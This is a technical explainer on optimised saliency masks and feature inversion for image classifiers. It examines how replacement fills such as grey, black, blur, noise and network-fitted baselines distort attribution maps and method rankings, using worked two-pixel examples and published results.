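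Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted every layer of a version of AlexNet for 100 ImageNet photographs. The remaining error rarely exceeded 20% of the average distance between the features of different photographs, and at the last layer it was 8.5%. Reconstructions from the convolutional layers looked like increasingly fuzzy copies of the original, while those from the fully connected layers contained similar parts in new arrangements. For one photograph of a flamingo, reconstructions from the last layers showed several copies of the bird or its parts, at different positions and sizes.

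Many different images therefore have nearly the same feature, and the penalty R and the random starting point determine which one the search returns. When Mahendran and Vedaldi greatly weakened the penalty, the features still matched very closely, but the images barely resembled photographs.

### From a reconstruction to a mask

Du, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Explanation of DNN-based Prediction with Guided Feature Inversion*, considered a simple way to turn an inversion x* into a saliency map, which is to take the relative difference between the two images at each pixel:

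s = (x₀ − x*) / x₀

They rejected the map because it was noisy, with very different values for neighbouring pixels of similar colour and texture. The inversion experiments help to explain the noise. Since x* is only one of many images that match the feature, a different starting point would give a different map. If the flamingo reappears in a new place, the difference is large at both the old and new positions, even though the feature still encodes the bird. Dividing by the original pixel also inflates the value wherever that pixel is close to zero. Even a clean map would have to be read in reverse, because a large difference marks a pixel that the feature does not determine.

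Du and colleagues instead allow only blends of the original photograph x and a fill r, using the usual masking formula. Each pixel that the mask keeps then has its original colour and position. They call the search guided feature inversion, and its objective is:

minimise over m: ‖F(x·m + r·(1 − m)) − F(x)‖² + λ · (average of m)

The first term is zero when the mask keeps the whole image, and the second increases with every pixel kept. This is the preservation game with a feature in place of a class score. One difference is that a class objective rewards a masked image that scores higher than the original, as happened with the porcupine, while the feature distance penalises a rise in any activation as much as a fall.

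Du and colleagues preserve the last pooling layer, because the fully connected layers after it discard much of the information about where things are. In VGG-19, a classifier from 2014, this layer has 512 channels of 7 by 7, or 25,088 numbers. To replace the deleted pixels, they considered an average colour, noise and blur, and used blur in their experiments.

### A mask built from channel maps

A mask with a free value at every pixel can still produce artifacts. Du and colleagues warn that it may consist of disconnected, noisy patches, and in their preliminary tests smoothness penalties helped only a little. They therefore build the mask out of the network's own channel maps:

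m = Σ_i ω_i A_i(x), with every ω_i ≥ 0

A_i(x) is the map of channel i for the original photograph, and ω_i is its weight. In VGG-19 the maps come from conv5_4, the convolutional layer just before the last pooling layer, which has 512 maps of 14 by 14. The method adds up the weighted maps, rescales the sum to run from 0 to 1, and enlarges it smoothly to the size of the image. The optimiser sets 512 weights instead of 50,176 mask values. A penalty on the sum of the weights replaces the penalty on the mask's area and is meant to leave only a few channels in use.

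The first algorithm starts with every weight at 0.1, so the first mask is an equally weighted sum of all the maps. In each of 10 steps, it builds the mask, blends the photograph with its blurred copy, runs the network on the result, and computes the feature distance plus 10 times the sum of the weights. It then uses the gradient of this total to adjust the weights and resets any negative weight to zero.

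The second algorithm takes over the resulting weights and runs for 70 more steps, halving the step size every 10. Its objective is specific to a class c:

minimise over ω: −P_c(x·m + r·(1 − m)) + P_c(x·(1 − m) + r·m) + Σ ω_i

This objective combines the preservation and deletion games, as does the one for Dabkowski and Gal's generator. It no longer includes the feature distance, so nothing requires the finished map to preserve the feature. The first stage only provides the starting weights.

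The rescaling step also weakens the penalty on the weights. Halving all 512 weights halves the penalty but leaves the rescaled mask unchanged, so a mask that covers most of the image can have as low a penalty as one that covers a small part of it. The penalty can influence which channels drop out during optimization, but it does not limit the mask's area, so the published algorithms do not search for the smallest region, which was the original objective.

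### What the two stages find

Du and colleagues illustrate the stages with a photograph of an elephant and a zebra. VGG-19 gave the photograph a probability of 95.3% for "African elephant" and 0.2% for "zebra". The first stage highlighted both animals. The second stage, run once for each class, separated them. The elephant map concentrated on the head, ear and trunk, and the zebra map on the striped body. This fits the two objectives, since the feature contains activations from both animals while each class probability depends mainly on one.

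The zebra map shows which pixels would support "zebra", a label to which the network gave very little probability. The same caution applies to a test with an adversarial example, an image with tiny changes designed to fool the network. The changes shifted the network's top label from "trailer truck" (95.8%) to "container ship" (48.0%), but the map for "trailer truck" still located the truck. Du and colleagues count this as evidence of robustness. This is useful for locating objects, but it does not explain why the network labeled the image "container ship".

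Du and colleagues tested the first stage alone on MSRA-B, a set of 5,000 images in which people had marked the most prominent object. They kept the pixels whose mask value was at least twice the average and compared them with the marked object. The masks did slightly better than two of six methods designed for this task, which dated from 2011 and 2012. They describe the overall result as comparable to the state of the art at the time. But the test measures agreement with people about which object stands out. They don't report the difference between the masked image's feature and the original, which is what the first stage minimises.

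One of their examples suggests that the match can be loose. In a photograph with several cars, the first-stage mask mostly covered the car in the centre, and Du and colleagues comment that this car is enough for the classification. But the first stage does not measure classification, and a mask that preserved the feature well would have to keep the other cars too, as in the beagle example. Ten steps also cannot move the mask far from the plain sum of channel maps, because Adam usually changes a weight by no more than about the step size, here 0.01. The weights therefore end up between roughly 0 and 0.2, so some channels can drop out, but none can count for much more than twice its starting weight.

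### How much do the channel maps contribute?

In the localisation test on ImageNet, the finished maps had an error rate of 38.2%. Du and colleagues compare this with 43.2% for the 2017 masks and 36.9% for Dabkowski and Gal's trained generator. They took the competing figures from earlier work rather than rerunning those methods on VGG-19, so part of the five-point gain over the 2017 masks may come from the network. Their table leaves out the best method in Fong and Vedaldi's comparison, which had an error rate of 38.7%.

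A second experiment varied the layer that supplies the channel maps:

| Layer supplying the maps | Size of the maps | Localisation error |
|---|---|---|
| pool4 | 14 × 14 | 54.0% |
| conv5_3 | 14 × 14 | 49.2% |
| conv5_4 | 14 × 14 | 38.2% |
| pool5 | 7 × 7 | 43.7% |

The best and worst layers differ by almost 16 points, three times the gain over the 2017 masks. Even the neighbouring layers conv5_3 and conv5_4 differ by 11 points, although they have the same number of maps at the same resolution. With maps from pool4 or conv5_3, the method did worse than the fixed box in the centre of the image, which had an error of 46.3%, so the optimisation evidently could not compensate for unsuitable maps.

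The pointing game allows a more direct comparison with Grad-CAM, which also combines a late layer's channel maps but uses a single gradient calculation and replaces no pixels. On PASCAL VOC 2007, with a version of VGG-19 adapted to that collection's 20 classes, Du and colleagues' maps scored 54.7% and Grad-CAM 55.0%, so eighty steps of optimisation with replaced pixels brought no measurable advantage over one gradient calculation. The plain gradient scored 53.1% and the centre of the image 48.3%. These figures are not comparable with those from 2019, since the centre of the image scored 69.6% in Fong and colleagues' test on the same collection.

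Together these results suggest that most of the localisation comes from the channel maps, which already show where the late layers respond. Du and colleagues don't report two runs that would confirm or rule this out, one with all the weights left equal and one with the same objectives and a free mask.

### SEAMS and the return to free masks

SEAMS, the July 2026 method of Trędowicz and colleagues, gives every pixel its own mask value again and keeps the feature distance to the end of the search. The user chooses a target g, which may be a class probability, the class token or all the patch tokens. The method computes y* = g(x) once for the untouched photograph and then solves:

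minimise over the mask and α: E_T[‖g(T(x̃)) − y*‖²] + 2α

Here x̃ is the masked image and α is a budget that limits how much of the photograph the mask can keep. T is a random alteration, such as a crop, rotation, reflection or colour change, and E_T is the average over such alterations. The target y* never changes, so the kept pixels have to produce it under many alterations. The random shifts in the 2017 method served a similar purpose. The fixed target causes a problem for patch tokens, because reflecting the image moves its content to other tokens, so even a mask that keeps the whole photograph has an error above zero.

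The mask comes from a positive number u at each pixel:

M = min(1, α · u / average of u)

Suppose four pixels have u = 1, 1, 1 and 5 and the budget is 0.5. The average is 2, so the mask values are 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 1 (the last is capped, down from 1.25). If the optimiser raises the 5 to 13, the average becomes 4 and the other three mask values fall to 0.125. Raising u at one pixel can therefore lower the mask values at others, and the finished masks are almost entirely zeros and ones without an extra penalty to enforce this.

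The fill mixes a heavily blurred copy of the photograph with a distractor, a copy whose shapes and colours are strongly distorted. A fully deleted pixel receives α parts distractor and 1 − α parts blur. The distractor is there to stop the search from relying on colours and textures that survive blurring. Its share shrinks with the budget, which starts at 0.25. For the class token of ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer, the budget ended at 0.086 on average, and by then the fill was more than 90% blur.

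The search takes 2,000 steps, or about 40 seconds per image on a consumer graphics card. Trędowicz and colleagues report these averages for ten photographs and ViT-S/16, with blur as the fill:

| Target | Final budget | Match with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Class probability | 0.017 | probability of 0.934 |
| Class token | 0.086 | cosine similarity of 0.918 |
| Patch tokens | 0.063 | cosine similarity of 0.689 |

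Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and is 1 when they point the same way. Two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.918 still differ by about 40% of that length. At 0.689 they differ by almost 80%, so the patch tokens of the masked images were far from the originals. The budgets for different targets aren't directly comparable, because the same penalty of 2α is weighed against squared distances of different sizes.

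An image of an ice-cream sundae with chocolate sauce shows the same pattern as the elephant and zebra example. ViT-S/16 gave "ice cream" a probability of 0.47 and "chocolate sauce" 0.44. The mask for the class token, with a budget of 0.105, covered both the scoop and the sauce. The masks for the two classes, with budgets of 0.016 and 0.014, each covered mainly the matching part of the dessert.

Trędowicz and colleagues also kept the masks fixed and changed the fill from blur to grey. The average similarity of the class token fell from 0.918 to 0.740. For masks that preserve a class probability, the average probability fell from 0.934 to 0.682, with large differences between photographs. The probability for a coucal (a bird) dropped from 1.000 to 0.261, while that for a carousel hardly changed. Trędowicz and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of the coarse context in the blur and state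 that the kept pixels are sufficient only together with the fill. Grey areas also make the image unfamiliar to the network, and this comparison cannot separate the two effects. Either way, a small sharp region roughly preserves the class token when the rest of the image is blurred, but much less well when the rest is grey.

### Do the masks depend on the network?

SEAMS masks clearly depend on the network's learned weights. Trędowicz and colleagues tested this because a mask that only traced the outlines in a photograph might look convincing whatever the network had learned. They replaced all of a network's weights with random ones and ran SEAMS again on 100 photographs. The new masks had a correlation of 0.278 with the originals, and their overlap was 0.042 of the area covered by either mask. Repeated runs on the trained network with different random seeds gave correlations of 0.83 to 0.87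 and overlaps of 0.52 to 0.62.

Masks also differ greatly between trained networks. Those from ViT-S/16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, a modern convolutional network, had correlations of 0.27 to 0.33 and overlaps of 0.12 to 0.13. The correlations were about as low as those between a trained and a random network, although the overlaps were three times as high. Trędowicz and colleagues conclude that the two designs often rely on different evidence.

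Another of their experiments supports a weaker conclusion. They kept the top 10% of pixels from each mask, filled in the rest from neighbouring pixels and measured the class probability on both networks. ViT-S/16 gave the class an average probability of 58.8% with its own masks and 60.3% with ConvNeXt-Tiny's, so it could evidently use the other network's pixels as well as its own. When a photograph contains many sufficient regions, small differences between networks may determine which one the search finds. The test is lenient, since scattered random pixels reached 51.6%, but it provides no evidence that the two networks need different pixels.

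That experiment concerned class probabilities. Trędowicz and colleagues do not compare SEAMS with other methods on feature targets, because the standard methods do not apply directly. Their feature targets come from the end of the encoder, just before the classifier. The same objective could also be applied to a layer halfway through the network, but no results are available for that case yet.

### Reading a blur at a hidden layer

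A simpler use of the feature distance needs no optimisation. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied programs that learn by trial and error, mostly on Atari video games. Their game-playing network takes the four latest frames, each 84 by 84 pixels, and passes them through three convolutional layers to a hidden layer of 512 units, from which it computes its output. Beylier and colleagues adapted a method that Greydanus and colleagues had introduced in 2018 to measure the effect of local blurring on the output. They measured it at the hidden layer instead:

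saliency at (i, j) = ½ ‖F(frames) − F(frames with a blurred spot at (i, j))‖²

The spot is a soft circle with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, applied only to the newest frame. Like Zeiler and Fergus's sliding square, it tests one place at a time, so the map does not show which places together would be enough to keep the hidden layer's activations unchanged.

In a version of Pong that Beylier and colleagues built, more than 60% of the saliency from this method fell on the background. This is probably partly due to the size of the spot, because a spot centred a few pixels from the ball still blurs the ball, and the map assigns the effect to the background pixel at the spot's centre. Two gradient methods also put more than 60% on the background. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes shares of the output back through the network, put more of the saliency on the objects, and Beylier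 and colleagues chose it as their main method.

Comparisons between programs were more consistent across saliency methods than the shares within a map. In the game Breakout, programs trained with two related learning algorithms, DQN and QR-DQN, depended strongly on the bricks according to all four methods, although the exact share varied.

The blur formula weights all 512 units equally, including any that barely affect the output. With relevance propagation, Beylier and colleagues first score each unit by its contribution to the output and keep the units that account for 90% of the total. They then trace each of these units back to the pixels and weight the resulting map by the unit's score. The two methods start from the same layer but treat different parts of it as the important feature.

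### A whole layer, one channel or one direction

A mask can preserve a layer in several senses, each with its own loss. Write x̃ for the masked image:

| Target | Loss | What can change freely |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | ‖F(x̃) − F(x)‖² | Nothing |
| One channel k | ‖F_k(x̃) − F_k(x)‖² | All other channels |
| One direction v | (v·F(x̃) − v·F(x))² | Any change that leaves the weighted sum v·F the same |

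A direction is a list of weights, one for each activation, and v·F is the weighted sum of the activations. Suppose a layer has two activations with values 6 and 2, and the masked image changes them to 5 and 3. With weights of 1 and 1, v·F is 8 for both images. But the first channel has changed by 1, and the squared distance for the whole layer is 2.

The whole-layer loss is less strict than it looks, because squaring the differences gives more weight to channels with large activations. A 10% change in a channel with activations around 100 counts 10,000 times as much as a 10% change in a channel with activations around 1. A mask can therefore have a low total loss and still lose most of the information in channels with small activations. Rescaling each channel before measuring the distance would prevent this, but it would also give more weight to channels that hardly affect the output.

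The choice of channels can matter a lot, as Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions show. The early layers of AlexNet consist of two separate groups of channels. Images reconstructed from one group contained mainly broad areas of colour, and those from the other mainly fine differences in brightness. A mask that had to preserve only the colour group could presumably blur much of the fine detail. Position matters too. When they reconstructed an image from only the central 5 by 5 positions of a layer, the recovered part of the photograph was sometimes much smaller than the region those positions connect to.

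If the feature F comes from the last layer before the classifier, each class score measures F along one direction. The score for class c is S_c = w_c·F + b_c, where w_c is the weight vector for that class and b_c is a constant. If the feature changes by Δ, the score changes by at most ‖w_c‖·‖Δ‖, so a mask that preserves the whole feature closely enough also preserves every class score. A mask that preserves only one score still lets the feature change in any direction perpendicular to w_c. This is why the mask for "ice cream" could drop the sauce, while the mask for the class token had to keep it. Du and colleagues used a pooling layer followed by three fully connected layers, so no single direction in that layer's feature corresponds to a class.

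## Why can a replacement value carry information of its own?

All the masks described so far depend on a fill, and a network processes the fill with the same weights as the rest of the image. The methods of Fong and Vedaldi and of Du and colleagues both insert values that people designed to be meaningless. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2019) object in *Quantifying Layerwise Information Discarding of Neural Networks* that "the designed values are not always meaningless".

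They give no example, but a feature computed from two pixels would provide one. A fixed grey has zero mutual information with the pixels it covers, but it can still carry information in the sense of raising or lowering the network's response. Anyone reading the saliency map will attribute that change to the deleted pixels.

### One deleted pixel, three results

Suppose an image has only two pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the feature is their difference, h = x₁ − x₂. For the image (0.9, 0.5), h is 0.4. Deleting the second pixel has a different effect with each fill:

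- With grey (0.5), h stays at 0.4, so the pixel looks irrelevant.
- With black (0), h rises to 0.9, so the pixel looks as if it had been suppressing the feature.
- With white (1), h falls to −0.1, so the pixel looks essential.

The image and the feature are the same in all three cases. Replacing pixel i's original value x_i with r_i changes any weighted sum of the pixels by w_i(r_i − x_i), where w_i is the pixel's weight. The change depends on the replacement value as much as on the original value.

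The preservation game gives equally inconsistent results. If the mask may keep only one pixel, the first is the better choice with a grey fill, because keeping it preserves h exactly. With a white fill, the second is better, because keeping it gives an h of 0.5, while keeping the first gives −0.1.

Unfamiliar input cannot explain these differences, because the formula for h has no training data and is equally valid for every pair of brightnesses. A real network may have the further problem that a masked image is out-of-distribution, but even a fill that looked perfectly natural could change the answer in this way.

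### When the mask can dim a pixel

Many optimised masks can take any value between 0 and 1, so they can also fade a pixel towards the fill. With a black fill, a mask value of 4/9 dims the first pixel from 0.9 to 0.4. If the mask also deletes the second pixel, the feature is 0.4 − 0 = 0.4, the same as before. The mask values now add up to 4/9, compared with 2 for the untouched image, so a penalty on mask area favours this mask.

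But the masked image is (0.4, 0), and neither brightness occurs in the original. The optimiser has set new pixel values as well as selecting pixels. Rounding the mask afterwards doesn't help, because a cut-off of 0.5 would delete both pixels and reduce h to zero.

The cheapest soft mask that preserves h exactly is different for each fill:

| Fill | h without x₁ | h without x₂ | Mask value for x₁ | Mask value for x₂ |
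|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Grey (0.5) | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| White (1) | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.8 |

The map marks only the first pixel when the fill is black or grey, and only the second when it is white. In 2019, Fong and colleagues introduced a penalty that pushes mask values towards 0 and 1, so the mask can no longer dim pixels. It then has to keep both pixels if the fill is black or white, but still only the first if the fill is grey. Strict keep-or-delete masks therefore reduce the disagreement between fills but do not remove it. In a full-sized image, the same freedom to adjust pixel values also allows the artifacts that Fong and Vedaldi found in 2017.

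### A fill is also a colour

The grey fill makes the second pixel look irrelevant because that pixel is already grey.

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, showed the same effect on photographs. They used integrated gradients, a 2017 attribution method that has no mask but needs a reference image r, which plays the part of the fill. The method follows a straight line from the reference to the photograph, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two:

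IG_i = (x_i − r_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (r + α(x − r)) dα

With a black reference, every black pixel has an importance of exactly zero. In one example with Inception V4, an ImageNet classifier, the map for a killer whale didn't highlight the black parts of the animal. Changing the colour of the reference only changed which pixels the map missed.

They also give the example of a model that predicts a patient's risk from measurements that include blood sugar, and has correctly learned that very low values are dangerous. If zero stands for "missing", a patient with a blood sugar of zero gets an importance of zero for that measurement, although the value would be fatal.

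Zero is even harder to defend as a replacement value in satellite images. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, point out that these images often contain bands outside visible light. Some radiation is always present in the near-infrared bands, and a value of zero has no physical meaning in thermal bands. Subtracting each band's average first would make zero a typical value, but then no map could mark pixels with typical values as important.

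Klotz and colleagues illustrate the problem with an aerial photograph that a classifier gave a 0.90 probability of being "agricultural land". Covering part of the farmland with a black rectangle raised the probability to 0.99, and blacking out most of the image still left it at 0.38. They attribute these results to the black fill, but other explanations are possible. The rectangle may have covered pixels that had been lowering the score, as happened with the porcupine, and the farmland that remained visible may have been enough for a probability of 0.38. They also note that farmland can fill so much of an image that covering a small patch leaves plenty of evidence. Repeating the test with the same rectangle in several colours would show how much of the rise was due to black.

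### The border of the hole

The feature h is also a simple edge detector, since it measures the difference between two neighbouring pixels. For the image (0.9, 0.9), which has no edge, h is zero. Replacing the second pixel with black raises h to 0.9 because the fill creates an edge. Filling a hole in a photograph likewise creates an edge along the hole's whole border, and Zeiler and Fergus found that the second layer of their network already responded to edges and corners.

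In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) give a rough measure of how much a foreign patch matters. They studied the last layer before the classifier in three ImageNet networks. For each channel, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a random 48-by-48-pixel patch into a corner. The borders of these patches were about as abrupt as those of the other patches they tested. The average activation fell from 2.98 to 2.68 in VGG19, from 0.18 to 0.16 in ResNet-50, and from −0.14 to −0.18 in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer.

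This is a drop of about a tenth for the two convolutional networks. Part of it may come from the choice of images, since almost any change to an image that strongly activates a channel is likely to lower the activation. But the patch covers only about 5% of a 224 by 224 image and sits in a corner. A mask in the preservation game often replaces 80% or more of the image and creates borders right next to the object, so the effect there could be much larger.

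### The shape of the hole

A mask can convey information through its shape alone. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Have We Learned to Explain?* for methods that train two networks together. The first, the selector, receives the whole image and selects which pixels to keep. The second, the predictor, receives only the masked image and predicts the class. The selector is meant to learn to keep the informative pixels.

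But the selector can also classify the input itself and encode the class in its choice of pixels. In the two-pixel example, the networks could learn a code in which keeping the first pixel means "h is positive" and keeping the second means "h is negative". The predictor could then give the right answer without using the brightness of either pixel.

Jethani and colleagues found an extreme case when they tested L2X, a 2018 method, on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. The selector could keep only one of each image's 784 pixels, but the predictor still named 96.0% of the digits correctly. The position of one pixel can convey up to log₂ 784 ≈ 9.6 bits, and naming one of ten digits takes only about 3.3. They also prove that encoding the class in the kept pixel's position is the best strategy under such an objective whenever the image determines the class and there are no more classes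 than pixels. If the objective penalizes each kept pixel, the optimal selector never keeps more than one.

To detect such codes, they trained a separate evaluator on images from which they had removed about half the pixels at random. Random masks contain no code, so the evaluator could learn only from the pixel values that remained. These are the accuracies on MNIST, where REAL-X is their own method, whose predictor also learns from random masks:

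| Method | With its own predictor | With the independent evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The evaluator's accuracy for L2X was little better than guessing. The same happened with chest X-rays, where the task was to recognise an enlarged heart. L2X reached 75.0% accuracy with its own predictor and 54.0% with the evaluator. Guessing would give about 50%.

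A code can also hide a relevant input. Jethani and colleagues built artificial data in which one variable controls which of the others determine the label. The selector can leave that variable out because the set it keeps already reveals the variable's value. L2X kept this variable in 24% to 62% of cases, depending on the dataset, while REAL-X kept it in every case.

These results do not carry over directly to a mask optimised for a classifier that is already trained, because that classifier could not have learned a code from the masks. A weaker form of the problem is still possible. A mask that removes a dog exactly along its outline leaves a dog-shaped hole, and a network that responds to outlines may respond to it. Coarse, smooth masks such as those of 2017 make exact outlines harder to draw. Testing a saliency map by retraining a classifier on masked images brings the original problem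 back, since the new classifier can learn whatever code the masks contain.

### Blur and noise

Blur avoids flat colours and hard borders, but it keeps part of the original. If a strong blur averages the two pixels of the example, the replacement value for each is 0.7. Deleting either one then lowers h to 0.2, so the two pixels look equally responsible. None of the three colours gave this result.

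Blurring a photograph changes areas of even colour the least, because each pixel there resembles its neighbours. Sturmfels and colleagues therefore describe a blurred reference as biased towards fine detail. If a network recognised lakes by their large blue surface, the map would mark the shoreline instead, because blurring hardly changes the surface.

Noise contains no information about the original image, but its effect depends on the objective. Suppose the second pixel is replaced with a random brightness between 0 and 1. The feature then ranges from −0.1 to 0.9 and averages 0.4, its original value, so the pixel would count as irrelevant if the objective used the average response. The feature distance averages the squared change instead, which is 1/12 or about 0.083, so the pixel would count as relevant. In a photograph, independent noise also adds a fine texture that ordinary images rarely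 have.

Sturmfels and colleagues note another weakness of a random colour, which is that it may happen to match the original pixel and make that pixel look unimportant. Averaging over many random references avoids this, but the user now has to choose a probability distribution instead of a colour, and they ask whether this has "simply postponed the problem". One option they consider is to use randomly drawn training photographs as references. This avoids consistently overlooking pixels of one particular colour, but it takes more samples to give a stable map.

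They also show how a fill can bias a comparison. On 1,000 correctly classified photographs, they deleted the pixels that each map ranked highest and measured how far the class score fell. Maps made with training photographs or uniform noise as the reference did better than most of the others, but maps made with a blurred reference did equally well when the test also deleted pixels by blurring them. The weighted sum shows why this can happen. For a linear model like this, integrated gradients gives each pixel a value of w_i(x_i − r_i), which is exactly how much the response falls when a test replaces that pixel with r_i, so no other ranking can do better on a test with the same fill.

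### Features that respond to what is absent

Black raises h to 0.9 because the second pixel has a negative weight. The feature responds to brightness in the first pixel and its absence in the second. Hesse and colleagues call this an encoded absence. By their definition, a unit encodes the absence of a concept in a given image if adding the concept lowers the unit's activation. A unit can do this if it has a negative connection to a detector for the concept and a positive connection to something else that keeps it active.

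A tiny network was trained to tell whether an image contains a green pixel. The output for "no green pixel" had a positive connection to a channel for red and blue and a negative connection to a channel for green. A standard attribution map for that output marked the red and blue pixels, which were present in every image, but did not show that green mattered.

To look for encoded absences in the three ImageNet networks, Hesse and colleagues found the image patches that activated each channel least. They pasted these into the same images as the random patches:

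| Average activation | VGG19 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 2.98 | 0.18 | −0.14 |
| Random patch | 2.68 | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Least activating patch | 0.94 | 0.03 | −0.24 |

The least activating patches lowered the activation far more than random ones in the two convolutional networks, and somewhat more in the transformer. This is good evidence that many channels react to specific content and not just to any foreign patch. Hesse and colleagues then inspected the patches qualitatively. In their examples, features of one dog breed suppress a channel that responds to a similar breed. A Leonberger's snout, for instance, suppresses a channel important for Border Collies.

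Encoded absences affect deletion maps in two ways. First, a photograph of a Border Collie contains no Leonberger snout, so no mask can mark the snout's absence, even though that absence is one reason the feature activates. Second, a fill can add or remove something that suppresses the feature. A fill texture that resembles the snout would lower the activation and make the deleted pixels look important. Covering a real snout would raise the activation, whatever the fill's colour.

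An experiment with photographs of skin lesions shows that the second effect can be large. Hesse and colleagues pasted a coloured patch into every benign training image and none of the malignant ones, and penalised the network for using the patch as evidence for "benign". It still classified only 17% of malignant images with patches correctly, because the patch counted against "malignant". Penalising this negative effect too raised the figure to 43%. In a network without the second penalty, replacing the patch with almost any fill would probably raise the score for "malignant", although the patch has nothing to do with disease.

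### Classifying the fill by itself

If a fill were neutral, a network that received nothing else should favour no class. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (*Back to the Baseline*, dated June 2024 and posted in December 2025) tested this with eight fills on ResNet50V2, a version of the ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet. They replaced the whole image with each fill and recorded the network's top five classes. The network predicted a class with high confidence for several of the fills ("most" according to the main text, "some" according to the appendix).

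Since 2022, researchers have used the term missingness bias for the systematic shift in predictions that replacement values can cause. Suppose a network labels a plain noise image as "television", and the same noise is used to replace deleted pixels. In a photograph of a television, the noise already supplies part of the evidence for the label, so a preservation mask may keep fewer pixels than it would with another fill. In a photograph of a beagle, the kept pixels must outweigh the evidence for "television", so the mask may keep more.

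Picard and colleagues then compared eleven fills on two measures:

- How much the fill removes. They measured the average class score, before conversion to a probability, as the fill replaced more and more of the image. A lower score counts as better removal.
- How unfamiliar the masked image is to the network. They took its activations and measured the distance to those of the most similar training image.

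The eleven fills included black, random colours, two kinds of noise, several average colours, and copies of the image with shuffled pixels or scrambled frequencies. Fills that removed more information also made the images less familiar, and none did well on both measures. This trade-off is a difficulty for deletion methods, but removal was measured by how far class scores fell, which is not the amount of information in the sense of entropy. The fills also did not include a blurred copy, the usual choice in the optimised masks described so far.

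How unfamiliar the images were also changed as the fill spread. Picard and colleagues tracked this in the same two kinds of test that Xing and colleagues used. The deletion test replaces the most important pixels first, while the insertion test starts from a pure fill and restores them first. Each test adds up the class scores from every step. In the deletion test, most of the total came from early steps, when the image was still close to a normal photograph. In the insertion test, about 80% came from images that were far from the training data. An image masked in the preservation game resembles an early stage of the insertion test, since it is mostly fill and only the most important pixels remain. It is probably also far from the training data, though Picard and colleagues did not study optimised masks.

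### Rankings that change with the fill

The choice of fill also affects which saliency method looks best. Picard and colleagues used the deletion test to compare more than 15 methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and the ranking changed greatly with the fill. A developer could therefore choose a fill that makes a favoured method win. The ranking was just as unstable for a vision transformer. Subtracting the deletion total from the insertion total, which other researchers had proposed as a more stable measure, did not solve the problem.

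Rankings from the insertion test were much more stable for the ResNet, though less so for the transformer. Picard and colleagues argue that this stability is misleading because whichever method restores a recognisable image fastest scores best, whatever the replacement value. This is plausible given how unfamiliar the early images are, but they did not test it separately, and some of the stability may be genuine.

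The ranking of saliency methods provably depends on the fill even in a linear model, where unfamiliar input cannot be the cause. With a zero fill, the best order for deleting pixels follows w_i·x_i, the weight times the pixel value. With noise added to the pixels, it follows the weights alone. So one group of saliency methods is optimal with a zero fill and another with added noise.

The second proof contains a sign error, as the two-pixel example shows. The noise lies between 0 and 1, so it brightens a pixel by 0.5 on average. Adding it to x₁ first gives h an average of 0.9 and then 0.4, a total of 1.3. Adding it to x₂ first gives −0.1 and then 0.4, a total of 0.3. The lower total is better, so the pixel with the negative weight should come first, but the published result starts with the highest weight. The general conclusion still holds, because changing the fill reverses the best order.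 With a zero fill, starting with x₁ gives a total of −0.5 and starting with x₂ gives 0.9.

### A fill fitted to the network

Picard and colleagues conclude that no single fill can be neutral for every network. They propose computing a separate fill for each network by searching for an image whose activations in the last layer before the classifier are all zero. Each class score then equals its constant b_c, so the image contributes nothing to the score.

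A free search over pixel values could produce artifacts, so they restrict it. They describe the image as a sum of waves and fix the strength of each wave at its average over the dataset. The optimiser can change only the phases, φ, which determine where the peaks of the waves fall:

minimise over φ: ‖F(image with phases φ)‖²

Picard and colleagues generated fills for nine networks, and the results looked very different from one another. On their two measures, these fills offered a better compromise than the eleven fixed ones. They acknowledge that the search may stop at an image whose activations are not quite zero.

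The two-pixel example shows a more basic difficulty. If the whole image is one colour, x₁ equals x₂ and h is zero, so black, grey and white all meet the requirement. Yet they give three different answers about the second pixel. The requirement constrains only the response to an image made entirely of fill, not the response to the mixture of fill and photograph that a mask produces.

Zero activations may also be far from the activations that any training image produces. The distance from zero to the nearest training image is the length of that image's feature vector, which is small only if some training image barely activates the layer. For a mask that preserves an earlier layer, the natural version of this proposal would use a fill that sets that layer to zero. Each layer would then have its own fill, so a difference between the maps for two layers could come from the fills.

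### "Compared with grey"

Defenders of fixed replacement values can reply that an explanation always involves a comparison. A map labelled with its fill has a clear meaning, such as which pixels matter compared with grey. On this view, the three results for the second pixel don't contradict one another, because each uses a different comparison.

Integrated gradients gives this reply a precise form. Its values always add up to the difference between the response to the image and the response to the reference, f(x) − f(r), whichever reference the user chooses. In the two-pixel example, where every plain reference has an h of zero, the values should add up to 0.4:

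| Reference | Value for x₁ | Value for x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| Grey | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| White | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Each row correctly breaks down the difference between the image and that reference. Sturmfels and colleagues add that the method's inventors knew it would ignore pixels of the reference colour. The inventors regarded this as part of what a reference means, since a pixel that matches it counts as missing.

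The reply is sound when the question already contains a comparison. If a doctor asks why a model gives one patient a higher risk than a patient with normal blood sugar, normal blood sugar is the right reference. But the reply also implies that a map cannot identify the responsible pixels unless the fill is specified. Two maps made with different fills can't be used to decide which pixels a network relies on, or which of two networks relies on them more. With blur, even maps made by the same method have different references, because each photograph is compared with its own blurred copy.

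The reply also leaves some of the earlier problems unsolved. A comparison with grey is useful only if the network responds reliably to a partly grey image. And a soft mask may not make the stated comparison. In the image (0.4, 0), for example, the first pixel is neither original nor black.

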